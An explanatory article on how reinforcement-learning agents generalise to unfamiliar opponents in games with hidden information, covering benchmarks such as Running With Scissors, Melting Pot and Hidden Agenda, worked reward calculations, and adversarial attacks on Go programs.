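# Generalisation to Unseen Opponents in Games with Hidden Information

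## What does it mean for an agent to generalise to an opponent it has never met?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, generalisation to unseen opponents is an agent's ability to play well against players that took no part in its training. A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In a game with several players, the reward also depends on what the others do, and during training the others are usually copies of the agent or agents that learn alongside it. People, rival programs and simple scripted bots may play quite differently. Much of the research uses games with hidden information, such as poker or the board game Stratego, where one player knows facts that another cannot see. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) posed the problem in its present form in *OPtions as REsponses*. They trained agents among themselves, then tested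 them on held-out opponents, which were reserved for the test.

Gin rummy, a card game for two, provides an example. Players draw and discard in turn, try to arrange ten cards into sets and runs, and may end the round by "knocking" once their unmatched cards total ten points or fewer. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, trained small neural networks on the game, first against random play, then against a growing pool of earlier versions, then with self-play added. The agents beat random play more than 99% of the time and tie with copies of themselves, but they lose to a scripted bot that none of them had trained with. The bot follows fixed rules for drawing, discarding and knocking, and doesn't try to guess the other player's hand, yet it beat the reigning self-play champion in 70.2% of games. After more than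 a hundred training runs, the strongest agent won 51.4% of its games against that champion and only 34.2% against the bot. The bot won despite using less information than the agents receive. Kelidari and colleagues did use the bot to choose which saved version of each network to keep, a small leak from test to training that favours the agents.

An agent may lose to an unfamiliar opponent because it is weak at the game, or because its strength depends on the opponents it trained against. The gin rummy result does not show which explanation is right, because nobody trained the same networks against the bot. Vezhnevets and colleagues made that comparison in two grid-world versions of rock-paper-scissors. Standard deep-learning agents learned to beat a fixed set of opponents when trained directly against it, but agents of the same design that trained only among themselves scored barely above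 chance against that set. The networks were capable of a winning policy, but self-play had not led them to one. A policy is brittle if it scores well against its training opponents and much worse against others.

### The parts of the game

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. It is "partially observable" because each player sees only some of the situation, and "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' actions. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines the game for $N$ players by the following parts.

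| Part | Meaning | In gin rummy |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | The complete situation at one moment | Both hands, the discards and the order of the remaining deck |
| Observation $x_i$ | What player $i$ sees of the state | Player $i$'s own hand and the face-up discards |
| Action $a_i$ | What player $i$ does | Draw a card, discard one, knock |
| Transition $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ | The probability of each next state, given everyone's actions | A draw moves the top card of the deck into a hand |
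| Individual reward $r_i$ | The number player $i$ receives | The score at the end of the round |

A player's information state is everything that player has observed and done so far. Different true states can share one information state. For example, a gin rummy player sees the same thing whether the opponent holds three kings or none. Game theorists use the term "information set" for the collection of states that a player cannot tell apart, as does *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy maps each information state to probabilities over actions, such as knocking nine times in ten with a particular hand and history.

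In self-play, an agent trains against itself, so one network may control both sides. In population play, several separate learners train together. For instance, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained six agents with the same design but different random seeds, matching them at random. They also called this self-play, and the term commonly covers both arrangements.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss, as when the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. In general-sum games, players can also gain or lose together. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries grow poorly unless someone takes time away from harvesting to clean the river.

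A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it is to play paper every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s average total reward when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The policies form an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$,

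$$U_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time.

A best response to a known opponent and an equilibrium policy can perform very differently against a new one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has learned to answer rock with paper earns the full +1 per round from the old opponent but loses every round to a newcomer who plays scissors. The equilibrium player breaks even on average against anybody, so it gains nothing from a bad opponent. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff against every opponent, but this guarantee does not extend to general-sum games. Suppose two players each pick A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing if they do not. "Both pick A" and "both pick B" are both equilibria, but an A-player who meets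 a B-player gets nothing, even though each always matched its own partner.

### Imperfect and incomplete information

"Hidden information" can mean either imperfect or incomplete information. Information is imperfect when players lack private facts about the current play, such as the cards in another hand. It is incomplete when the rules or payoffs are not common knowledge. Poker between experienced players has imperfect but nearly complete information, since they all know the hand rankings. The test games of Vezhnevets and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues have both imperfect and incomplete information, because an agent sees only part of the map and has to discover the rules by playing.

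An agent sometimes discovers things about a game that its developers did not know. In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot to play one-against-one matches of the video game Dota 2. A professional player noticed that the bot had learned to cast certain spells from outside its enemy's field of vision, which denies the enemy a charge on a useful item. The developers had not known of that rule, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

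Two kinds of ignorance can make an agent lose to an opponent it has never met. It may misjudge what the opponent is hiding, or it may not have learned what some moves are worth because nobody played them in training. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat the two together by representing whatever is unknown about a player as a "type", assigned by chance at the start like a hand of cards. An unseen opponent is then a type that never occurred in training.

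### The opponent as part of the environment

From one player's seat, the other players are part of the world. Fix the policies of everyone except player $i$. The probability that action $a_i$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $h_{-i}$ stands for the other players' information states, which the state $s$ now has to include. This is the game's own transition rule, averaged over what the others might do. Rewards average in the same way. Leibo and colleagues use this reduction to define a test: once the policies of the unfamiliar "background" players are folded into the transitions and rewards, what remains is a smaller game for the "focal" players under evaluation.

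A new opponent can change the agent's reward function even when the rules stay the same. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, playing paper earns an average of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per round. Against an opponent who plays scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each, playing paper earns an average of −0.7.

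A new opponent can also lead the game into positions that never arose in training, where the network's output is more or less a guess. When information is hidden, the same move can imply different things depending on who makes it. Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. If they raise only with strong hands, a raise means their hand is strong, but if they raise with every hand, the odds are still even after a raise. An agent that learned to interpret raises by playing the first kind of opponent will overestimate how often the second kind has a strong hand.

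An unseen opponent is the multi-agent counterpart of test data. Developers test an image classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on, and they can test a game-playing agent against opponents it didn't meet in training. Leibo and colleagues point out that creating a new test environment for a single-agent learner takes about as much work as making a new computer game, whereas a multi-agent test can reuse an existing game with a newly trained set of other players, called a background population. They built more than 80 tests this way.

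The parallel with supervised learning is not exact, because supervised training and test examples normally come from one distribution and each example stands alone. In *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) observe that games between agents are linked. For example, if Alice usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Charlie, those results carry information about Alice against Charlie. The paper therefore calls generalisation weak when two agents that met in training meet again, intermediate when both appeared in training but never together, and strong when the agents themselves are new, which is the only case with a fully unseen opponent.

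Changing the opponent is also different from changing the map or the game. A new opponent changes only $\pi_{-i}$, while the states, observations, actions and rules stay the same. A new map changes where play starts and which moves are possible. A new game usually changes the observations and actions, so the old policy cannot run. An agent can have experience with one of these kinds of change but not another. For example, the strategy game Generals.io generates a new map for every match, so an agent can train on many different maps while playing only against itself.

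Melting Pot also forbids further learning during the test. A policy's parameters stay fixed, but it can still adjust to an unfamiliar player during a game because it acts on everything it has observed so far.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

The mildest test of generalisation pairs an agent with one trained by the same algorithm from a different random seed, a procedure known as cross-play. Agents can fail even this test. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied cooperative play, where the unfamiliar agent is a partner. They found that agents trained with a method called SAD coordinated well with themselves but failed with every other SAD agent, because each training run had settled on its own arbitrary conventions. The researchers' remedy, Other-Play, changes the training objective to discourage such conventions.

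In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trained with Other-Play do worse with partners whose training code was written differently. They used a cooperative game called Yokai and made 22 implementations of the algorithm, varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight seeds of each and kept the 11 implementations whose agents played competently with themselves. Agents from different seeds of the same implementation scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85. For this one algorithm and game, partners from a different implementation were about as hard to play with as partners from a different seed.

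Opponents produced by a different method are further from those the agent met in training. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) makes this distinction by separating cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between algorithms. Scripted bots and humans also count as opponents produced by a different method. The gin rummy agents failed against such opponents, but other agents have succeeded. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent solely against its current self, in a game where each player sees only the cells near their own territory. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat a rule-based bot 13–0 and a learned bot, whose training had begun with imitation of expert games, 22–1. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*,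 Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined self-play with search during the game, and their agent beat the most decorated human Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

The hardest new opponent is an adversary, a player trained or coached to beat this particular agent. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot faced humans both as ordinary new opponents and as adversaries. It beat one top professional 10–0 and another 6–0. OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to beat it any way they could. Some lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell, a situation far from anything in its training.

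In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues automated the search for such weaknesses. They froze KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, and trained an adversary only on games against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters. Using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to amateurs. Go has no hidden information, so this kind of failure can occur without it. Training KataGo against the known attack did not fix the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new adversaries that won 91% of games against one such retrained version and 56% against a later, stronger one.

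Success against one kind of newcomer is therefore poor evidence of success against another. Against strangers and outsiders, the agent's score is an average over players chosen without reference to it. Against an adversary, the score approaches the agent's minimum over all players, which is the idea behind exploitability, a worst-case score. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's average against any group of players is at least this minimum, but even a good minimum can be a low score. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often cannot be exploited, but only breaks even on average against a bot that always plays rock.

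## What makes a game with hidden information a good test?

A game can show whether an agent generalises to new opponents only if the right way to play depends on the opponent and the agent has some way to find out who it is facing. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their two versions of rock-paper-scissors, Running With Scissors and RPS Arena, to meet these conditions. They also wanted games that needed little computing power to run. The strategy video game StarCraft is a harder challenge, but they judged that its complexity and the computing power it needs could rule it out for basic research.

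### Running With Scissors and RPS Arena

In Running With Scissors, two players start at random positions on a 13-by-21 grid. Each sees only a 4-by-4 area around itself, about 6% of the grid. Thirty-six evenly spaced tiles each hold a rock, a paper or a pair of scissors. Eighteen of these hold the same item in every episode, and the other 18 get a random one. A player picks up an item by stepping on its tile, which leaves the tile empty. Both players start with one item of each kind, so neither can hold only one kind.

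The episode ends when one player tags the other, or after 500 steps. A tag works if the other player is inside the 3-by-3 area in front of the tagger. It makes no difference who tags whom, because the reward depends only on the two inventories. Let $v^0$ and $v^1$ list how many rocks, papers and scissors each player holds, in that order. The rewards are

$$r^0 = \frac{v^0}{\lVert v^0\rVert}\, M \left(\frac{v^1}{\lVert v^1\rVert}\right)^{\top} = -r^1, \qquad M = 100\begin{bmatrix}0 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

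The rows of $M$ stand for a player's own items and the columns for the opponent's, so paper against rock is worth +100. The double bars are the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by it makes the reward depend on the proportions in an inventory, not its size.

Suppose the opponent has collected rocks and holds (6, 1, 1). Multiplying $M$ by this inventory gives 100 × (0, 5, −5), the value of each rock, paper and pair of scissors against that opponent before dividing by the norms. A player with (1, 6, 1) has a total of 100 × (0 + 30 − 5) = 2,500. Both inventories have a norm of √38, so the player wins the confrontation with a reward of 2,500 / 38, or about 65.8. A cautious player with (1, 2, 1) also wins, but has a total of 500 and a norm of √6, so it earns 500 / (√6 × √38), or about 33.1, roughly half as much.

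| Inventory against (6, 1, 1) | What the player did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6, 1) | Collected five papers | 65.8 |
| (2, 6, 1) | Collected five papers and a stray rock | 63.3 |
| (1, 6, 2) | Collected five papers and stray scissors | 50.7 |
| (1, 2, 1) | Collected one paper | 33.1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Collected nothing | 0 |
| (1, 1, 6) | Collected five scissors | −65.8 |

Every row and column of $M$ adds up to zero, so a player can earn 0 against any opponent without skill by keeping one of each item. To earn a positive average against a mixed group of rock, paper and scissors players, an agent has to choose its items based on which opponent it faces.

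RPS Arena puts five players on a grid of 13 by 42 squares. Items lie in random positions and grow back after a player takes them. The reward for a tag follows the same formula, but the episode continues afterwards. Both players' inventories reset, and the loser reappears at a random position, where it stays frozen for 50 steps. An empty tile is weaker evidence about any one opponent here, since any of the four may have emptied it, and the item on a full tile may have grown back.

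Later versions changed the scoring. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) divides each inventory by its total number of items instead of its Euclidean norm, so the proportions act as the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. With the same matrix $M$, the committed and cautious players above would earn 39.1 and 15.6 under this rule, which penalises caution more heavily than the original. The matrix in *Melting Pot 2.0* also has entries of 10 instead of 100, and players see a 5-by-5 area. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the games share a name.

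### What the design requires

Four properties make Running With Scissors useful as a test, and taking each away shows what it contributes.

**No strategy dominates.** Each of the three items is best against one kind of opponent and worst against another. Agapiou and colleagues built the same collect-and-confront game around the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so in a single encounter an agent can play perfectly while ignoring its opponent. When encounters repeat, the best choice can depend on the opponent. Some of the test partners cooperate until somebody defects against them and then defect for the rest of the episode, so an agent does better by cooperating with them.

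**A player can scout for the opponent's hidden commitment, but this takes time and risks losing reward.** Players cannot see each other's inventories, but they can see which tiles are empty. If a tile that always starts with a rock is empty, a player can infer that somebody took a rock, but an empty random tile reveals only that something was taken. The far end of the grid can be 20 steps away, and the opponent keeps collecting in the meantime. If the opponent tags a scout who has gathered nothing, the scout earns 0 instead of the 65.8 it might have had.

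If both players could see the inventories, an agent would only have to look up the counter to what it saw. If they could discover nothing, the game would be one-shot rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once with nothing to infer from. An agent could then repeat a habit from training or mix its moves, but neither would show that it can infer what an unfamiliar opponent will play. A network that has learned nothing may even appear to play optimally, because the equilibrium is to choose each move with equal probability. *NashDreamer* (2026), which introduces a learning algorithm for zero-sum games, avoids this problem by doubling the stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. At equilibrium, players then choose scissors only a fifth of the time, and a player who chooses evenly loses an average of a third of a point per round to one who always plays rock.

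Scouting also allows deception. One of the test opponents in *Melting Pot 2.0* learned to scout its rival's choice and collect the counter. An agent can beat this opponent by appearing to go for rock, waiting for it to commit to paper, and then collecting scissors. In another of the paper's tests, some opponents collect only one item before each of the first two confrontations and then switch strategy. The test also includes opponents that start the same way but never switch, so that an agent cannot use this start to predict a switch.

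Hidden information can also make no difference to play. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) describe three ways this happens in cooperative games: the hidden facts are irrelevant to the task, a player can infer them from what it already sees, or no player can discover them. They studied the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of small battles in which each soldier is a separate agent with a limited view. They trained soldiers that observed only the time step and their own identity number. These soldiers won as often as soldiers with normal vision on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. The units and starting positions on each map never changed, so a memorised sequence of moves often worked. Running With Scissors would have the same weakness if every opponent collected rocks, since an agent could go straight for the paper without looking.

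Ellis and colleagues improved the battles by varying the units and positions and restricting what teammates could see. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) points out that they gave no measure of how much the hidden information then mattered. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a possible measure in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They train otherwise similar agents with different amounts of information about the state and compare the scores. For example, they use a version of Battleship, in which a player fires at squares to sink hidden ships. One agent is told only whether its last shot hit, another also gets a record of all its hits and misses, and a third sees the ships.

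The agent with the record is the fairer comparison, because a player could have kept that record itself. In one-shot rock-paper-scissors, an agent that knew its opponent's move would always win, and no player could match it through memory or scouting. The comparison can also mislead if the agents differ in other ways. In simulated robot-control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that networks with memory and partial information often outscored memoryless networks with full information.

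**A strategy takes many steps to carry out.** The agent therefore has time to observe signs of the opponent's plan, and choosing the right strategy can be tested separately from executing it. Against the rock collector, an agent that misreads its opponent and gathers five scissors earns −65.8, while one that chooses correctly but gathers only one paper earns 33.1. The first agent needs to choose a different strategy, while the second needs to gather more paper. If "play paper" were a single action, the game would test only the choice, and if both players chose simultaneously, there would be nothing to scout.

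**Developers can recover the hidden facts afterwards.** After an episode, they can let the learning algorithm use what the opponent saw, though the agent never receives this information during play. Vezhnevets and colleagues compare this to an athlete watching a replay. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) describes a related method that trains a predictor of the opponent's intentions on the opponent's later actions.

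A game that doesn't always reveal its hidden information afterwards can be just as difficult, but it is harder to learn from. A poker player who folds may never see the other hand, and so may never find out whether the opponent was bluffing. Researchers who run their own simulator can record the hidden information themselves, so this matters mainly when the opponents are people or the game runs on someone else's platform.

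### Hidden roles

Players can also be uncertain about who is on their side. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) introduces a five-player game inspired by party games such as *Among Us*. Four players are Crewmates and one is the Impostor, who knows everyone's role. All five move around a map of connected rooms, and each sees an area of 11 by 11 squares. The Crewmates try to carry enough fuel cells to the centre of the map, at most two at a time. The Impostor tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game.

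A vote starts when an active Crewmate outside the beam's reach sees the Impostor use the beam, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. For 25 steps, the players can vote for a suspect or abstain. They see one another's votes and can change their own, but they have no other way to communicate. A player who receives at least half of the final votes from active players is out of the game. The Crewmates win by delivering the fuel or voting out the Impostor, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate remains active. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

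In Running With Scissors, a player chooses what to collect and can change its mind, whereas in Hidden Agenda the roles are assigned at random and stay fixed. Crewmates can work out the roles from behaviour, but the evidence is unreliable. In one game that Kopparapu and colleagues describe, the Impostor tried to freeze a Crewmate and missed. The others seemed unsure which of the two had fired and voted out the innocent Crewmate. The Impostor then missed a second Crewmate, who kept voting against it until the group removed it.

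The same experiments show how much recovering the hidden facts can help learning. Kopparapu and colleagues gave their agents two extra training signals based on the true roles. The part of the network that estimates future rewards received every player's role and distance, and another part learned to predict the roles from the agent's own observations. With these signals, the Impostor came to win mainly by freezing in five of ten training runs, while the Crewmates won mainly by voting in three and by delivering fuel in two. Without them, the Impostor came to win mainly by freezing in all ten runs. The researchers removed both signals together, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

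The differences between runs also make Hidden Agenda a promising source of unfamiliar opponents. An agent trained in a run where the Crewmates vote well has had very different practice from an agent trained in a run where the Impostor freezes nearly everybody.

### Hidden dice and hidden moves

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) compared learning algorithms on dice and board games with much simpler rules. In its version of Liar's Dice, two players each roll two five-sided dice in private. They take turns claiming how many of the four dice show a certain face, for example "two fours". Each new claim must raise the number, or raise the face without lowering the number. A player can instead call "liar", and both then reveal their dice. The caller wins if the last claim was false and loses if it was true.

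Players cannot see each other's dice, so their only evidence is the claims, and a claim means different things from different opponents, as a raise does in poker. Suppose a player without any fours hears the opening claim "two fours". Calling "liar" is right against an opponent who would open this way on any roll, because they have the pair of fours only one time in 25, but it always loses against one who makes the claim only with a pair of fours. The game therefore tests generalisation, but an agent may get only a few claims to work with.

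Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe hide moves rather than dice. Phantom tic-tac-toe is ordinary tic-tac-toe except that neither player sees the other's marks. Dark Hex is played here on a 3-by-3 rhombus of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom and the other the left edge to the right, again without seeing the opponent's pieces. Players discover a hidden piece by trying to move onto it. A player who does so picks another cell under the "classical" rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

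| Game | Cost of trying an occupied cell | Information states | First player's average result if both play an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Does not apply | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, classical | None | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Dark Hex, abrupt | The turn | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, classical | None | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | The turn | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

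A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The two versions of each board game differ only in whether a player who discovers an opposing piece loses the turn, so comparing them shows the effect of letting the player try again. In classical Dark Hex on this small board, the first player can always win. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, sets out the winning strategy. For each situation, the strategy lists cells to try in order. The list has one more cell than the number of opposing pieces the player has not yet found, so at least one attempt must succeed. The researchers checked the strategy against an opponent that moves at random. Such an opponent can produce every possible sequence of replies, so a strategy that never loses to it cannot lose to anyone.

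An agent that had learned this strategy would beat every new opponent when playing first, without inferring anything about them. Classical 3-by-3 Dark Hex therefore fails the requirement that no strategy dominates, even though half the moves are hidden. Testing the agent as the second player is still informative, because the results depend on the first player's mistakes. The winning strategy does not work under the abrupt rules, and the researchers suspect that no winning strategy exists on a 4-by-4 board.

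### A game about information alone

In most of these games, players gather information to achieve some other goal, so an observer may not know why a player made a move. In Stratego, for example, a player might advance a piece to bluff, to identify an opposing piece, or to capture it. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) removed this ambiguity by scoring players only on how well they locate the opponent's king.

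InfoChess uses an 8-by-8 chessboard without captures. Each king starts on one of four back-row squares, chosen at random. On each turn, a player moves one piece other than the king, then moves the king, and then assigns probabilities to the squares where the opposing king might be. The score for the turn is the probability the player gave to the king's true square. Every piece moves one square in any direction and sees the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also see along the lines they move along in ordinary chess, and pawns block the opponent's view. An agent that only tries to see as much as possible stops gaining information after about 10 to 15 turns, so each side has 25 turns to leave time for hiding to matter.

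The InfoChess scoring rule lets human players name a single square instead of filling in the whole board, but it does not reward honest probabilities. If a player believes the king is on one square with probability 0.7 and on another with probability 0.3, reporting these numbers earns an average of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Putting all the probability on the more likely square earns an average of 0.7. InfoChess scores therefore measure how well a player finds the most likely square more than how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

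Murphy wrote several rule-based agents and trained another by reinforcement learning. Among the rule-based agents, those that used a learned model of the king's position scored higher, and those that hid their own king kept their opponents' scores down. The reinforcement-learning agent beat all of them, but it had trained against every one of them, so its wins don't show how well it would play against unseen opponents. The model of the king's position did face a new kind of opponent, because it had learned from games between random players and players that maximised their view. The model's predictions were less accurate late in games against the reinforcement-learning agent, which suggests that this agent moved in ways the model had not learned to predict.

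Murphy trained the model on the king's true square, whereas a player normally sees only whether the king is in view and, if so, where. Suppose the king is always on the first of two hidden squares. A model that divides the probability evenly between them will predict "not in view" just as accurately as one that puts it all on the first. Training on the player's observations alone would not necessarily correct the mistake, so access to the hidden facts matters here too.

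InfoChess also does not test how well a player responds to what it has inferred, as Running With Scissors does. A player scores as soon as it locates the king, without needing to follow up with a long and suitable response. A high score is clear evidence of inference, but the same agent could still respond badly in another game.

### What small games leave out

Running With Scissors has three basic strategies, all known to its designers, so they can build opponents that use each one and specify the right response in advance. But an agent could pass with three stored responses and a rule for choosing between them. Nobody can list the strategies of poker or Stratego in this way, so success in Running With Scissors does not show that an agent could cope with a kind of plan it had never encountered.

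Small games may also contain few unfamiliar positions. Rudolph and colleagues make this criticism of Leduc Hold'em, a miniature form of poker often used to test algorithms. An agent does well there by learning very precise probabilities for a few situations that keep recurring. In a large game, it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never visited. The dice and board games in the table have millions of information states, but are small enough for a computer to calculate a policy's worst-case result exactly, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

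Social interaction in these games is also limited. Every confrontation in Running With Scissors and RPS Arena is zero-sum, so the players involved have nothing to negotiate. Agapiou and colleagues note that alliances are possible in principle with more than two players, but they see no obvious way to form one in the eight-player version. Hidden Agenda has teams, but its players communicate only by voting, whereas people playing such games talk to accuse one another, defend themselves and lie.

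## How is play against unseen opponents measured?

Researchers measure play against unseen opponents in two main ways. The first is to test agents against a set of opponents kept out of training, which requires deciding in advance how those opponents will play. The second is cross-play, in which researchers repeat the same training from different random seeds and pair agents from different runs. Cross-play avoids having to design the opponents' behaviour, but all the unfamiliar players then come from the same training method.

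### Building a set of held-out opponents

Vezhnevets and colleagues made their test opponents by training 14 agents together, once for Running With Scissors and once for RPS Arena. Twelve of the 14 received extra reward for committing to one item, with four agents each for rock, paper and scissors. A rock specialist received an extra 10 for every rock it picked up and lost 5 for every paper or pair of scissors. If the three items are equally common, an agent that picks up everything gains nothing extra on average, since (10 − 5 − 5) / 3 = 0, so it has to be selective to benefit. The other two agents received only the game's normal reward. They were included for robustness, presumably so that the specialists would also practise against players with no fixed commitment.

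The researchers trained the agents under test separately. For each design, they trained six agents by having them play one another, and repeated this five times to produce 30 agents. Agents that train together affect one another's learning, so these 30 agents count as five independent results. The researchers also trained agents of each design directly against the specialists to find out how much reward they could get.

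Leibo and colleagues extended this approach to many games with Melting Pot. They summarise it as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the physical part of a game, such as the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a set of held-out players, which the researchers call bots. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long and in any way they like, but never with the bots. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

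In a game with $N$ players, let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is a focal player (one of the agents under test) and 0 if it is a bot, and let $m$ be the number of focal players. The main score is the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\big], \qquad \pi_i \sim \begin{cases} f & \text{if } c_i = 1\\ g & \text{if } c_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

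Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward in an episode, $f$ is the population under test, $g$ is the background population, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, each with a fresh draw of players. If two focal players earn 12 and 6 alongside six bots, the score is 9, whatever the bots earn. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' rewards separately, since agents might do well while harming everyone around them.

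The mix of players determines what a scenario tests. In resident mode, focal players outnumber bots, so the scenario tests whether a group that trained together still functions when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players, who often have to work out the local conventions and follow them. Universalisation mode has no bots. The program picks one trained policy and uses copies of it for every player, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a different job. This mode doesn't measure generalisation to strangers, but it helps explain failures.

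The bots are mostly trained networks too. A designer decides what a bot should do and rewards it for the relevant events, so it learns the behaviour much more easily than it would from the game's own reward. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and writes a short script to switch between them. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only while other players are cleaning. The researchers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with familiar and unfamiliar bots, and reject it if it does not behave as intended. They do this because the bots will also face unfamiliar players, and a bot that stops behaving as intended with them makes a poor test.

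### How far training and test scores diverged

Leibo and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, which Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced for games with several players. Each algorithm also had a "prosocial" version, in which the players shared their rewards during training. Leibo's team trained an "exploiter" directly on each scenario as a rough upper limit and used an agent that acts at random as a rough lower limit.

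The table gives five of the results. Its last column shows how far the agent got from the random score towards the exploiter's score, calculated as (test − random) / (exploiter − random).

| Scenario and agent | Training | Test | Random | Exploiter | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters: OPRE | 29.5 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 | 47% |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters: prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 | 2% |
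| Territory: Rooms, visiting aggressors: A3C | 236.3 | 27.3 | 1.8 | 273.4 | 9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting cooperators: A3C | 7.1 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 55.7 | 54% |
| Running With Scissors, against a rock specialist: OPRE | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.39 | 20% |

In Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone does worse than if they had hunted hare. Prosocial OPRE had the highest training score of the six agents but the lowest score when placed among hare hunters, so choosing an agent by training score would have meant choosing the worst one for this scenario. According to Leibo and colleagues, prosocial agents learned only to cooperate because everyone they met in training cooperated too.

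How robust an agent appears can depend on how many unfamiliar players it meets. In Territory: Rooms, players earn reward by claiming parts of a map whose rooms suggest a fair division. When one aggressive bot joined eight A3C agents, the agents still averaged 186.4, or 91% of the range for that scenario. A single A3C agent among eight aggressive bots scored 27.3. The eight agents mostly met their own training partners, so their high average is little evidence of how one of them would do alone among unfamiliar players.

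A test score can also be higher than the training score. The Prisoner's Dilemma agent earned over four times as much from unconditional cooperators as it had in training, because such players are easy to take advantage of, but it still earned only about half of what an exploiter did. The raw difference between training and test scores therefore depends on both how well the agent adapts and how generous the new players are. In Running With Scissors, the training score doesn't reflect skill, because the game is zero-sum and symmetric, so agents that play among themselves always average zero.

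The largest drop came in universalisation mode, where copies of a single agent fill every place. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions going. OPRE agents averaged 237.9 on it in training but 1.5 in universalisation mode. Some agents had learned to do one part of the work and to rely on others for the rest.

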